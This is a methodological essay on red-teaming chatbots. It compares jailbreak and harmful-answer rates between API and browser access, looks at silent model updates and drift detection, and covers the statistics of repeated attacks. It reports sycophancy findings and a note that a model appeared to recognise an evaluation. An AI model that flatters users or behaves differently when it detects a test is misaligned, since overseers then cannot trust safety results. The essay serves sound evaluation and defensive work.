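GPT-4o showed 1.7 times as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. If we treat the conversations as independent, the gap of 5.3 has a standard error of about 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the chat interface, but the gap in negative behaviour is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.8. The gap in positive behaviour is larger, at 1.8 with a standard error of 1.0, but is still weak evidence. It would be safer to say that Kirgis and colleagues found a difference for GPT-4o and no clear difference for GPT-5 than to call this an inverted trend, as they do.

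The study also ran only one conversation per opening message in each condition, so it can't show how much results vary between repeated runs on the same route. Some variation is possible because Kimi K2 wrote new messages in response to each reply, so two conversations with the same opening could differ even on the same route. The grading added further noise, as the two assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41. The assistant who pasted messages into the chat interface also graded the replies, and therefore knew the route. However, the main results were the same when GPT-5 graded the conversations.

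The cause of the GPT-4o gap is uncertain. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API names that Kirgis and colleagues used match the models in ChatGPT, but the API requests went through OpenRouter, a broker that the ChatGPT requests did not use. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that this router operated in the API.

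In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed more positive than negative behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. The router could explain this difference if it rerouted conversations in which the user seemed unwell, but five conversations of each kind are too few to tell. The gap narrowed as the conversations went on and had closed by the last few turns, so a shorter test would have found a larger difference.

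### A hundred sensitive statements

Lipphardt and colleagues studied moderation, meaning refusals, warnings and evasive answers. In October 2025 they sent 100 statements and questions on subjects such as religion, politics and hate speech to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, both in the browser and through the API. Their abstract reports that the models moderated 18% of browser responses, compared with 9% of API responses for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT.

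These figures come from GPT-4o judging which of the two responses to each statement was more moderated, so they don't measure how often each route moderated. For Gemini, it chose the browser response 18 times and the API response nine times, and judged both equally moderated 66 times. By GPT-4o's verdicts, Gemini moderated 84% of browser responses and 75% of API responses, while ChatGPT moderated 74% and 69%.

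Each combination of statement, model and route got only one response, so some of the differences must come from sampling. If the route made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 about 47% of the time.

The result also depends heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Gemini: browser more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: browser more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
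|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators, working together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three judges chose the browser more often, and Lipphardt and colleagues take this as confirmation. But the people saw almost no difference, and Claude's verdicts on ChatGPT matched theirs for only 14% of the statements. The judges apparently knew which route each response came from, because the verdict categories name the routes. A fourth judge, a classifier that read each response separately, labelled 82% of browser responses and 58% of API responses as moderated. It flagged more ChatGPT responses in the browser (86%) than through the API (26%), but fewer Gemini responses in the browser (78%) than through the API (89%).

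The prompts also differed between the API and the chat pages. Lipphardt and colleagues wanted to begin every trial with the same two-sentence instruction. They sent it as a system prompt through the API, but the chat pages have no field for one, so there they put it before the statement in the user's message. Models can treat system prompts and user messages differently, even when the wording is the same. Putting the instruction in the user's message on both routes, or leaving it out, would fix this. A set of harmless statements would also have helped, as Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge, by showing how often the judges see moderation where there is nothing to moderate.

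The study is a reasonable first look at the question, but it doesn't establish that browsers moderate more.

### Suicide-related questions

Cantor and colleagues provide much stronger evidence because they repeated every trial. They sent each of 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk, to five models 100 times through the API and 100 times through the browser, for 30,000 responses. A judge model classified each response by whether it answered the question directly. Direct answers made up 77.4% of API responses and 62.2% of browser responses. For the very-high-risk questions, the rates were 24.8% and 4.6%.

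The averages hide large differences between models. Adding up the published counts for individual questions gives the following rates of direct answers:

| Model | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, browser | High risk, API | High risk, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 5.8% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude | 48% | 0% | 95% | 61% |
| Grok | 43% | 2.7% | 99% | 18% |
| Gemini | 16% | 14% | 65% | 85% |
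| Llama | 17% | 0.2% | 80% | 38% |

On the very-high-risk questions, Claude answered directly most often of the five models through the API and least often in the browser. ChatGPT answered directly least often through the API and second most often in the browser. Which of the two appears safer therefore depends on the access route. The difference between ChatGPT's API and browser results also reverses between the two risk levels, which its overall average does not show.

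Some of these gaps are too large to be chance. Claude directly answered one question about firearms in all 100 API trials and none of the 100 browser trials. But only six questions were very high risk, and three of them got almost no direct answers from any model by either route, so the gap at that level comes from the other three. In the study's regression, the odds of a direct answer in the browser were 0.09 times the odds through the API, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.10. That narrow interval assumes that the route has the same effect on every question, which the counts for individual questions contradict.

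The judge, which was blinded to the model and the route, was reliable overall, agreeing with human labels on 96.3% of 300 responses. Agreement was lower, at 90%, on the high-risk questions. Cantor and colleagues report agreement by risk level but not by route, so their results don't show whether the judge made more mistakes on one route than on the other.

A lower rate of direct answers in the browser is only partly a sign of better safeguards. A direct answer may be dangerous when the question is about methods, but it is usually what a person needs when they say they are having suicidal thoughts and ask for advice. Grok answered that request directly on every API trial and never in the browser. Some indirect answers also weren't refusals. In two of the published examples, the chatbot explained that its web search had found nothing useful.

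The two routes differed in several ways. Cantor and colleagues ran the API trials at a temperature of 0.7 with no system prompt, while the browser products used their own settings. The API requests went through Azure for GPT-5.3 and Grok, Bedrock for Claude and Llama, and Google for Gemini. The researchers checked some of the Bedrock responses against Anthropic's own API and found no sign of extra filtering. They also ruled out the default filter in Google's API as the reason for Gemini's unusual pattern. They don't describe a similar check for Azure, so a filter there could partly explain ChatGPT's low API rate.

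They also compared automated browser trials with 330 responses collected by hand from three of the products and found a correlation of 0.985. This is reassuring, but a correlation can be high even if one method gives consistently lower rates, so the average difference would have been a better check.

### Whether one route is generally safer

If companies add safeguards to their chat pages and leave developers to build their own, the API should produce more harmful answers than the browser. Anthropic and Meta told Proof News that the election safeguards on their chatbots did not extend to their APIs. When the outlet asked Claude in 2024 whether climate change is a hoax, Claude firmly rejected the idea on Anthropic's chat page but replied through the API that there were reasonable arguments on several sides.

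The evidence mostly suggests that models answer requests for harmful information more directly through an API than in a browser. In the suicide study, four of the five models did so overall, but Gemini did the opposite.

On other behaviours, the browser often did worse. Wang and colleagues measured sycophancy by giving models two versions of a personal dispute, one with the user in the right and one with the user in the wrong, and checking whether the model took the user's side both times. The systems avoided this 79% of the time through the API and 67% in the browser. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3 through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower in the browser (90.8% against 93.9%). *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave psychological questionnaires to seven models, found lower hostility scores through the API. The paper calls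 this surprising because one might expect chat pages to have stronger safety restrictions.

Even on a single prompt, the browser can produce higher scores than the API for one model and lower scores for another. In February 2026, Scarso and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro gave their pseudo-scientific claim a credibility score of 15 through the API and 36 in the browser, while Grok 4.1 Fast gave it 75 through the API and about 5 in the browser. The Grok browser figure probably reflects a fault, since 13 of the 15 answers were a bare zero and the other two were 40 and 42. Three months earlier, Grok's API and browser scores were only three points apart. Neither route consistently produced more refusals. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a score on all 15 browser trials and none of its API trials, but the only other refusals in the study were from GPT-5.1 Chat through the API, on 9 of 40 trials.

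Scarso and colleagues conclude that results consistently differ between the routes, though the direction of the difference varies. Their figures don't fully support this, because results differed by less than three points between routes for three of the eight models they tested on both in February. They also ran the API at temperature 0 and couldn't control the temperature in the browser, which may account for some of the smaller gaps.

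Whether the chat page or the API is safer depends on the model, the behaviour and sometimes the individual question, and a result from one can't be adjusted by a standard amount to predict the other. A tester who wants to know what the public can get from a chatbot has to test the chat page, even if that means fewer trials. If she is concerned about apps that other developers build on the model, she should test the API with the system prompt and filters those apps use. Testing the API without a system prompt shows what a developer gets before adding safeguards.

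## Comparing model versions over time

In the invented case, the company released a new model a month after the tester's first success, and her prompt failed on it. To find out whether the update caused the failure, she has to compare the two versions using the same access route, harness and judge. She also has to know which version she was testing each time, and a model's name doesn't always identify the version.

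### What a model name identifies

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot at any time. For example, Kirgis and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the alias gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". Two teams that use this alias a month apart may be testing different snapshots.

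Even a snapshot name identifies only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on managing model updates, notes that providers also change safety policies and serving infrastructure behind the same endpoint. A tester who logs only the model's name will have no record of such changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples from 2025. The version of Grok on X ran with altered system prompts in three incidents, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or bad updates. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

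A model's reasoning setting can hide a change in its weights. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, a copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately, so they don't show what an ordinary update does. But they are a good reason to compare versions under the same reasoning setting, and to run the comparison both with and without reasoning.

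### Whether the prompts or the method still work

After an update, the tester can replay her saved prompts, or she can run the attack method again from scratch against the new version. Suppose she runs an automated attack against each version, with the same limit on attempts, and then tries both sets of prompts on both versions. These figures are invented:

| | Success rate on old version | Success rate on new version |
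|---|---|---|
| Prompts written against old version | 40% | 10% |
| Prompts written against new version | 12% | 38% |

If she had replayed only the old prompts, she would have reported that the update cut the success rate by three-quarters. But the attack still succeeds about two times in five when someone uses it to write prompts for the new version. The update protects against people who copy old prompts but does almost nothing against people who have the attack software. Testing the new prompts on the old version confirms this, because they do just as badly there, succeeding 12% of the time.

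The table is fair only if each rate comes from fresh trials of every final prompt the attack produced, including prompts that never worked during the search.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, also recommends testing each update on two sets of requests, a regression set that stays the same and another set that is new each time. The regression set makes results comparable over the years, but it becomes less informative once it is public, because a developer can block its exact wordings.

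### Prompts chosen because they worked

Testers usually save the prompts that succeeded and replay those on the next version. This can make an unchanged model look much safer than before.

Replaying only the prompts that succeeded before can make an unchanged model look safer. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a success probability (p) of 0.1. About 100 succeed. A month later, she replays those 100 on the unchanged model, about 10 succeed, and she wrongly concludes that the company has fixed 90% of the problem. The 100 prompts were no more effective than the other 900 and had succeeded by chance. If she also replayed the 900 failures, about 90 would succeed, and she might report them as new vulnerabilities. Across all 1,000 prompts, about 100 would succeed in each round.

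The size of the error depends on how much p varies between prompts. In the earlier example, the one-shot rate is 30% and the variance between prompts is 0.15, so the all-of-2 rate is 0.30² + 0.15, or 24%. On an unchanged model, 80% of the saved successes (24% / 30%) would work again, and the tester would wrongly count the other 20% as repaired.

Running new trials on the old version removes this error, because the lucky prompts then fail on both versions, but a related error remains. Suppose each version always complies with 200 of the 1,000 prompts and always refuses the rest, and the two sets of 200 overlap only by chance, in about 40 prompts. If she retests both versions on the 200 prompts that worked on the old one, the old version will comply with all of them and the new version with only about 40, or 20%. The new version will look far safer however often she repeats the trials, even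 though both versions comply with the same number of the 1,000 prompts.

A fair comparison of two model versions requires prompts that nobody chose because they worked on one of the versions. Lists of published jailbreaks don't meet this requirement, since people mostly publish the ones that worked.

### Running the versions side by side

While both versions are available, the tester should run them in the same sessions, mixing their trials and using the same harness, settings and judge. She also needs to know how much one version's outcomes vary between runs. *RADE* proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal. But with the earlier value of W = 0.06, two runs of the same version will differ on about 12% of prompts, so 12% drift between versions would not be evidence of a change.

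Kaplan calls the comparison of a model with itself a null test. The nearest published precedent he finds is a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions again, and Kaplan cites figures of 2.8% and 7.0% for the disagreement between its answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study compared explicitly different versions, although people often cite it as evidence that models change without notice.

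Detecting small changes requires very large samples. In Kaplan's example, a model's rate of bad behaviour rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the earlier formula, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 4,000 independent trials on each version. He therefore asks researchers who find no change to report how large a change they could have missed. An average over many kinds of request can also hide a change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven types of behaviour did not change, although the scores for two of them clearly did.

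He also argues that a judge's mistakes cancel out if they are the same before and after the update. They may not be the same, because an update can change how a model words its refusals, and a judge may misread the new wording more often. The tester therefore needs human labels for each version, just as she does for different models.

Comparisons between versions also depend on what the judge measures. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared harm ratings for older and newer models and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors. Refusals fall in the lowest category of the study's harm scale, so a model can score well by refusing often, and a successor that refuses less can score worse even if its answers are no more harmful. The study recommends reporting refusals separately.

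Developers compare versions of their models in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. A reader should check whether the developer ran the old model again or copied its earlier score, and whether the test set changed between the two tests. It is just as important to check where the prompts came from, because a new model tested on prompts that defeated the old one will probably look better even if it is equally vulnerable to fresh attacks.

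Comparing versions is also difficult because models can often recognise tests. Kaplan cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. If a new version recognises tests more often than the old one, a lower attack success rate may be weak evidence of how it behaves with real users.

### GPT-5 between August and October 2025

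Kirgis and colleagues found an apparent change under a single alias. They took the opening messages for their long conversations from SpiralBench, a benchmark that had tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o through the API in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch. With GPT-5 as the judge, they compared those results with their own API conversations from early October that began with the same messages.

In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October it showed more positive behaviour than negative. Kirgis and colleagues describe the October imbalance as the same order of magnitude as August's, though their human graders' scores give a ratio of only 2.6. GPT-4o behaved about the same in both runs.

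A tenfold imbalance is unlikely to have reversed by chance, even with only 14 conversations per model in each run, but the paper gives no standard errors for August.

A difference in how the two runs were conducted is harder to rule out as an explanation. Another team collected the August data, although SpiralBench's creator is a co-author of the paper. According to the paper, SpiralBench used the model providers' own endpoints, while the October conversations went through the broker OpenRouter. SpiralBench also graded nine behaviours, and the October team graded eight. Most such differences should have affected GPT-4o too, so its stable results are evidence against this explanation.

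But GPT-4o is an imperfect control. In October its negative score was more than 40 times its positive one, so a moderate change in the harness could have gone unnoticed. Its stability also doesn't rule out a fault that affected only GPT-5, such as a default setting the broker applied to that model.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the model behind the alias, which is meant to point to whatever model ChatGPT is using. In mid-October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health. This fits the direction of the change, but he didn't say when the restrictions reached the API. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this by rerunning the August version through the alias, because the alias now points to a different model.

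OpenAI's documentation says that the alias follows ChatGPT, so a change behind it is not evidence that dated snapshots drift. Kirgis and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a model's behaviour can change this much while its version stays the same. The August result may well have been correct for the August model, but it needed a date and, if possible, a snapshot name.

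### Detecting an unannounced change

A tester can check for silent changes by sending a fixed set of monitoring prompts at intervals and comparing the responses. Because the responses vary anyway, she needs a two-sample test, which estimates how often two sets of responses would differ this much if they came from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the responses:

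1. Choose a set of prompts and collect several responses to each. These are the reference sample.
2. Later, send identical requests with the same settings and collect the same number of responses.
3. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Average these counts for pairs within the reference sample (A), pairs within the new sample (B) and pairs with one response from each (C). The test statistic is A + B − 2C.
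5. Pool all the responses, shuffle them at random into two new groups and recalculate the statistic. Repeat this about a thousand times.
6. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a statistic at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two responses from the same sample match at 12 positions on average, and two from different samples match at 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9, or 6. If the model hasn't changed, responses from different samples should match as often as those from the same sample, and the statistic should be close to zero.

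Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the chance that it detects a real change, for watermarking (altering the text so that software can identify it later) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money). They used 25 prompts with an average of ten responses each, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. Median power was 77.4%, but the test detected 8-bit quantization every time in Llama 3 70B and only 8% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate. A finding of no change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

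When researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights that Meta had published. The same test can compare one provider's model on two dates, as long as someone collected the reference sample before the change.

Later methods are cheaper or more sensitive. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of the models' output with a standard statistical test. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team used log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances a model gives to possible next tokens, which some APIs return with each response. In trials on small models with slight modifications, their method scored 0.915 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, while Model Equality Testing scored 0.670 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

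They then sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for up to several months and flagged 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose users might expect the most stability. They could not confirm the changes. Two of the companies they asked didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

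The method flagged no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Tracking time across those endpoints totaled 6.9 years, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, assuming the method would have caught every change. It did flag a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, so a model that is stable on its developer's service may still change elsewhere.

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. The team monitored 53 endpoints with up to five of these prompts, sending each prompt three times a day. Two equally likely tokens would produce the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time,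 so the team counted a change only if the difference persisted for at least four days. In 23 days they found eight changes, one of which matched a provider's public changelog.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it makes each choice. With five such questions and 250 requests per check, they reliably detected when a service had replaced one of 16 models with another. Replacing a whole model is a larger change than many updates. They also found that a different configuration of the same model could trigger an alarm, so an alarm doesn't reveal its cause.

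These tests detect changes in a model, but they don't measure its safety. Some can detect a single step of further training, which may have no effect on refusals. They can also miss changes that matter to a red-teamer, such as a new filter that blocks only dangerous requests and so leaves the response to "x" unchanged. The tester should therefore include some of her own red-team prompts in the monitoring set, and treat an alarm as a reason to rerun her safety tests.

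An evaluator has to account for repeated checking. If she tests an unchanged model every day at the 5% significance level, she has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. At the 0.1% level, the chance is 3%.

### When a version is withdrawn

Testers can compare two versions side by side only while the old one is still available. Gao and colleagues obtained data from only one of Anyscale's endpoints because the company withdrew them during the study. A model's name may also keep working after the model is withdrawn. Together AI, whose changelog entry confirmed one of the eight changes, had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. A tester who reran an old script after the redirect would have received the new model's answers under the old name and could have mistaken any difference for a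 failure to reproduce her result.

Companies may also withdraw a model from one access route before another, or bring it back. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, complaints from users led Altman to announce that GPT-4o would return to ChatGPT for paying customers. If a model is about to leave the chat page but remain in the API, the tester should run her browser trials first, because API trials can't replace them later.

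If the old version is no longer available, a tester has to compare new results with saved ones. She can judge all the saved responses again with her current judge, but she can't repeat the old trials to check for a fault in the harness. As a control, she can store an open-weight model on her own computer, keep its software and settings unchanged, and test it alongside the commercial model each time. If the attack success rate on the control changes by more than chance would explain, something in her own procedure has changed. If it stays the same, her procedure is a less likely explanation for a difference between the commercial versions, although the provider may still have changed a filter or a system prompt along with the model.

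## Analysing repeats, routes and versions together

In the invented case, the tester changed the access route and then the model version, with only one or two trials each time. A crossed design instead tests every prompt on every route and every version, several times each. With 100 prompts, two routes, two versions and five trials of each combination, that makes 2,000 trials. Suppose they give these success rates per trial:

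| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| API | 30% | 15% |
| Browser | 12% | 12% |

The update halved the success rate through the API, from 30% to 15%, but left it at 12% in the browser, so the gap between the routes shrank from 18 percentage points to 3. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on another. A tester who had tried only the old version in the browser and the new version through the API would have seen success rates of 12% and 15%. She might have concluded that the update made the model slightly less safe, though it didn't on either route.

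Interactions take many trials to measure. Here the interaction is the difference between the two gaps, 15 points, and its standard error is twice that of the average route gap. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average route gap would therefore take four times as many trials.

As before, the tester should run the trials in shuffled rounds over several days, but each round should now include every prompt once in each of the four combinations. She also has to use exact replay so that the prompts are identical in every combination.

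### A model with an effect for each condition

The table of averages ignores which prompts succeeded where. A mixed-effects logistic model uses every trial and keeps track of the prompts. It works with odds, p/(1 − p), because adding effects directly to a probability could push it below 0% or above 100%. For prompt i, the model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁R + b₂V + b₃RV + uᵢ + sᵢR + tᵢV

R is 0 for the API and 1 for the browser, and V is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. Adding a term to the log odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so each term is easiest to understand as a multiplier:

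| Term | What it represents | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | A typical prompt, API, old version | Odds of 1 to 4 (20%) |
| b₁ | Effect of the browser | Halves the odds, to 1 to 8 (11%) |
| b₂ | Effect of the new version | Halves the odds, to 1 to 8 (11%) |
| b₃ | Interaction of route and version | Doubles the odds, so the update has no effect in the browser |
| uᵢ | How strong prompt i is everywhere | A strong prompt has 8 times the odds, or 2 to 1 (67%) |
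| sᵢ | How prompt i departs from the usual route effect | A browser filter recognises its topic and cuts its odds by a further factor of 10 |
| tᵢ | How prompt i departs from the usual version effect | The developer trained the new version to refuse this wording |

The strong prompt succeeds 67% of the time through the API on the old version, which is odds of 2 to 1. In the browser, those odds are halved and then divided by ten, which leaves 1 to 10, or a 9% success rate. The b terms are fixed effects, which apply to every prompt. The u, s and t terms are random effects. Each is assumed to follow a bell curve centred on zero, and fitting the model estimates the width of each curve.

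The prompt effect is usually large. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a model of this type to jailbreak attempts and estimated a variance of 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants. A prompt one standard deviation above average therefore had nearly seven times the usual odds of success, while a participant one standard deviation above average had only about twice the usual odds.

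Researchers often leave out the s and t terms. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) included separate effects for 363 prompts and 18 raters, and let the effect of the model depend on the language and form of the prompt. But it had no term for individual prompts that work unusually well on one model. Leaving out such terms amounts to assuming that every prompt responds the same way to a change of model or route, which usually makes the intervals too narrow. The suicide study by Cantor and colleagues had this problem.

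Fixed effects also describe a typical prompt, whose success rate can differ from the average across prompts. If a typical prompt succeeds 5% of the time and the variance between prompts is 3.67, the average success rate is about 13%, because the strong prompts raise it. The tester should use the fitted model to calculate the average rate for each route and version, and report these rates alongside the odds.

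The statistical model can give unreliable estimates when a combination has no successes, because the log odds of a zero success rate are minus infinity. This happened in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, where one type of image never worked on Claude. The paper treated the model's large estimate for Claude as descriptive only, and based its main conclusions on direct comparisons of the same prompts. This approach is sensible for any small red-team study.

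### The McGill audit

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) shows how much these choices matter. The audit tested four chatbots against categories of harm in Bill C-34, a proposed Canadian online safety law. The McGill University team wrote ten harmful objectives and ran each in English and French. An attacker model held a conversation of up to 20 turns with the chatbot, and a judge model scored every reply. A run counted as a success if any reply scored at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

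They tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the API and the browser, and Meta AI only in the browser because it had no public API. Pairing these seven systems with 20 objectives (counting each language separately) gives 140 cells. They ran each cell three times, for a total of 420 attacks, of which 145 succeeded.

| System | Successful runs out of 60 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, API | 37 | 62% |
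| ChatGPT, browser | 23 | 38% |
| Gemini, API | 37 | 62% |
| Gemini, browser | 40 | 67% |
| Claude, API | 1 | 2% |
| Claude, browser | 4 | 7% |
| Meta AI, browser | 3 | 5% |

The audit crosses objectives with routes, but it does not cross versions. The ChatGPT model tested through the API was GPT-5.3-chat. In the browser, OpenAI served the team's free account a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, 93% of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 the rest. Route and model changed together, so no regression can separate their effects, however many runs are added. Steel and colleagues acknowledge this. Gemini's browser version also switched between two models.

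Only Claude had the same named model, Haiku 4.5, on both routes. It had one success through the API and four in the browser, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36 on Fisher's exact test). The test calculates how often chance alone would split the successes at least this unevenly.

### How much three runs are worth

In 27% of cells, the three runs did not all have the same outcome. The share was 50% for Gemini, 35% for ChatGPT, 10% for Meta AI and 5% for Claude. Steel and colleagues conclude that a single passing test is weak evidence of safety. This is true for this kind of attack, because an attacker who failed once on Gemini or ChatGPT would often have succeeded on another attempt.

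They also call the 27% a lower bound on how unpredictable a product is for its users. That goes too far, because the attacker wrote new messages in every run, so some of the disagreement came from the attacker and not the product. An exact replay might have produced fewer split verdicts. The low figure for Claude doesn't show unusual consistency either, because a system that almost never complies will nearly always get the same verdict three times in a row.

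The split verdicts are more useful for estimating how much the repeats resemble one another. If every objective had the same success probability p, three runs would split in 3p(1 − p) of cells. For ChatGPT, with a rate of 62% on one route and 38% on the other, that would be 71% of cells. The actual figure was 35%, about half as many, because some objectives nearly always worked and others hardly ever did. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this resemblance:

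r = 1 − 35/71 ≈ 0.5

An r of 0 means repeats of one objective are no more alike than runs of different objectives, and an r of 1 means the repeats always agree. The same calculation gives an r of about 0.27 for Gemini. Both are rough estimates from 40 cells.

With m runs per objective, the variance of the average success rate is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

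design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

This formula is equivalent to the earlier one for prompts and repeats, with r = B/(B + W). For ChatGPT, three runs per objective and an r of 0.5 give a design effect of 2, so the 60 runs on each route provide as much information as 30 independent runs.

ChatGPT's success rate was 23 points lower in the browser than through the API. If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for this gap would be about 6 to 41 points. Doubling the variance widens the interval to −1 to 48 points, which includes zero.

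Even this interval may be too narrow, because the English and French versions of an objective are not independent. If they resemble each other as closely as repeats in one language do, each of the ten objectives has six related runs, the design effect rises to 3.5, and the interval becomes −9 to 56. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports this effect on a mathematics test that asks each question in several languages. Treating related answers as a group raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88, which is also a design effect of about 3.5. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

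The right interval depends on whether the claim covers only the prompts on the list or all prompts of their kind. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which announces the US standards agency's guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, calls performance on the listed prompts "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all prompts of their kind "generalized accuracy". NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

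ChatGPT's two routes may be such a case. For the 20 objectives in the audit, only the variation between repeats matters, and the interval for the gap is about 11 to 36 points. The browser product complied less often on these objectives. We can be less sure that it would do so on other requests of the same kinds, and the different model could be the cause of the gap.

### Comparing the same prompts on both routes

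The wider intervals for ChatGPT do not account for both routes being tested on the same objectives. In a paired comparison, the tester subtracts one route's success rate from the other's for each prompt, then averages the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Subtracting removes much of the variation between strong and weak prompts, because a strong prompt tends to raise both rates.

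Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts once through the API and once in the browser. Twenty succeed on both routes, 20 only through the API and eight only in the browser. The success rate is 40% through the API and 28% in the browser, a gap of 12 points. The 95% interval for the gap is −1 to 25 points if she treats the routes as separate samples, but 2 to 22 points if she pairs the outcomes by prompt. The gap comes entirely from the 28 prompts that succeeded on only one route.

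Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it needs no extra trials. The gain is larger when the same prompts tend to succeed on both routes. In the McGill audit, ChatGPT helped with creating non-consensual intimate images in all six runs on each route, and with cyberbullying in all six runs through the API and four of six in the browser, so the objectives' success probabilities were probably somewhat correlated between routes. If the correlation were 0.5, the interval would run from 4 to 43 points with pairing, compared with −1 to 48 without it. Calculating the true figure would require the outcomes for each objective.

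For quantities without a simple formula, such as any-of-k rates, the tester can use resampling, also called the bootstrap:

1. Draw prompts at random from her list, with replacement, until she has as many as she started with. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take all its trials on every route and version.
3. Calculate the rates and differences she is interested in.
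4. Repeat several thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The second step is to keep the repeats of each prompt together when resampling. Resampling individual trials would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. In the McGill audit, each draw should be one of the ten objectives with all its runs in both languages.

Ten is too few for this method to work well. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow. For paired yes-or-no results, every version he tried was still too narrow with 100 items. He recommends an adjusted formula by Bonett and Price for such data, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

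His simulations cover one run per item. With several runs, a simple alternative is to calculate one difference per prompt and use the t distribution, which allows for small samples. With ten prompts, a bootstrap interval for an average is typically about 18% narrower than the t interval. The tester also has to correct for the judge's errors before relying on either method, since resampling the judge's verdicts reproduces any mistakes in them.

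### Testing many categories at once

During the audit, Google released a new version of Gemini Flash, and Steel and colleagues repeated all 60 API runs on it. The total hardly changed, but some categories moved a lot:

| Category | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate images | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Cyberbullying | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All six categories | 35 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

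In a separate policy memo, Steel and colleagues say that a single update left the overall failure rate roughly unchanged, while the rates for individual harms moved in opposite directions. When each harm is tested separately, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for self-harm and 0.015 for cyberbullying, both below the usual threshold of 0.05.

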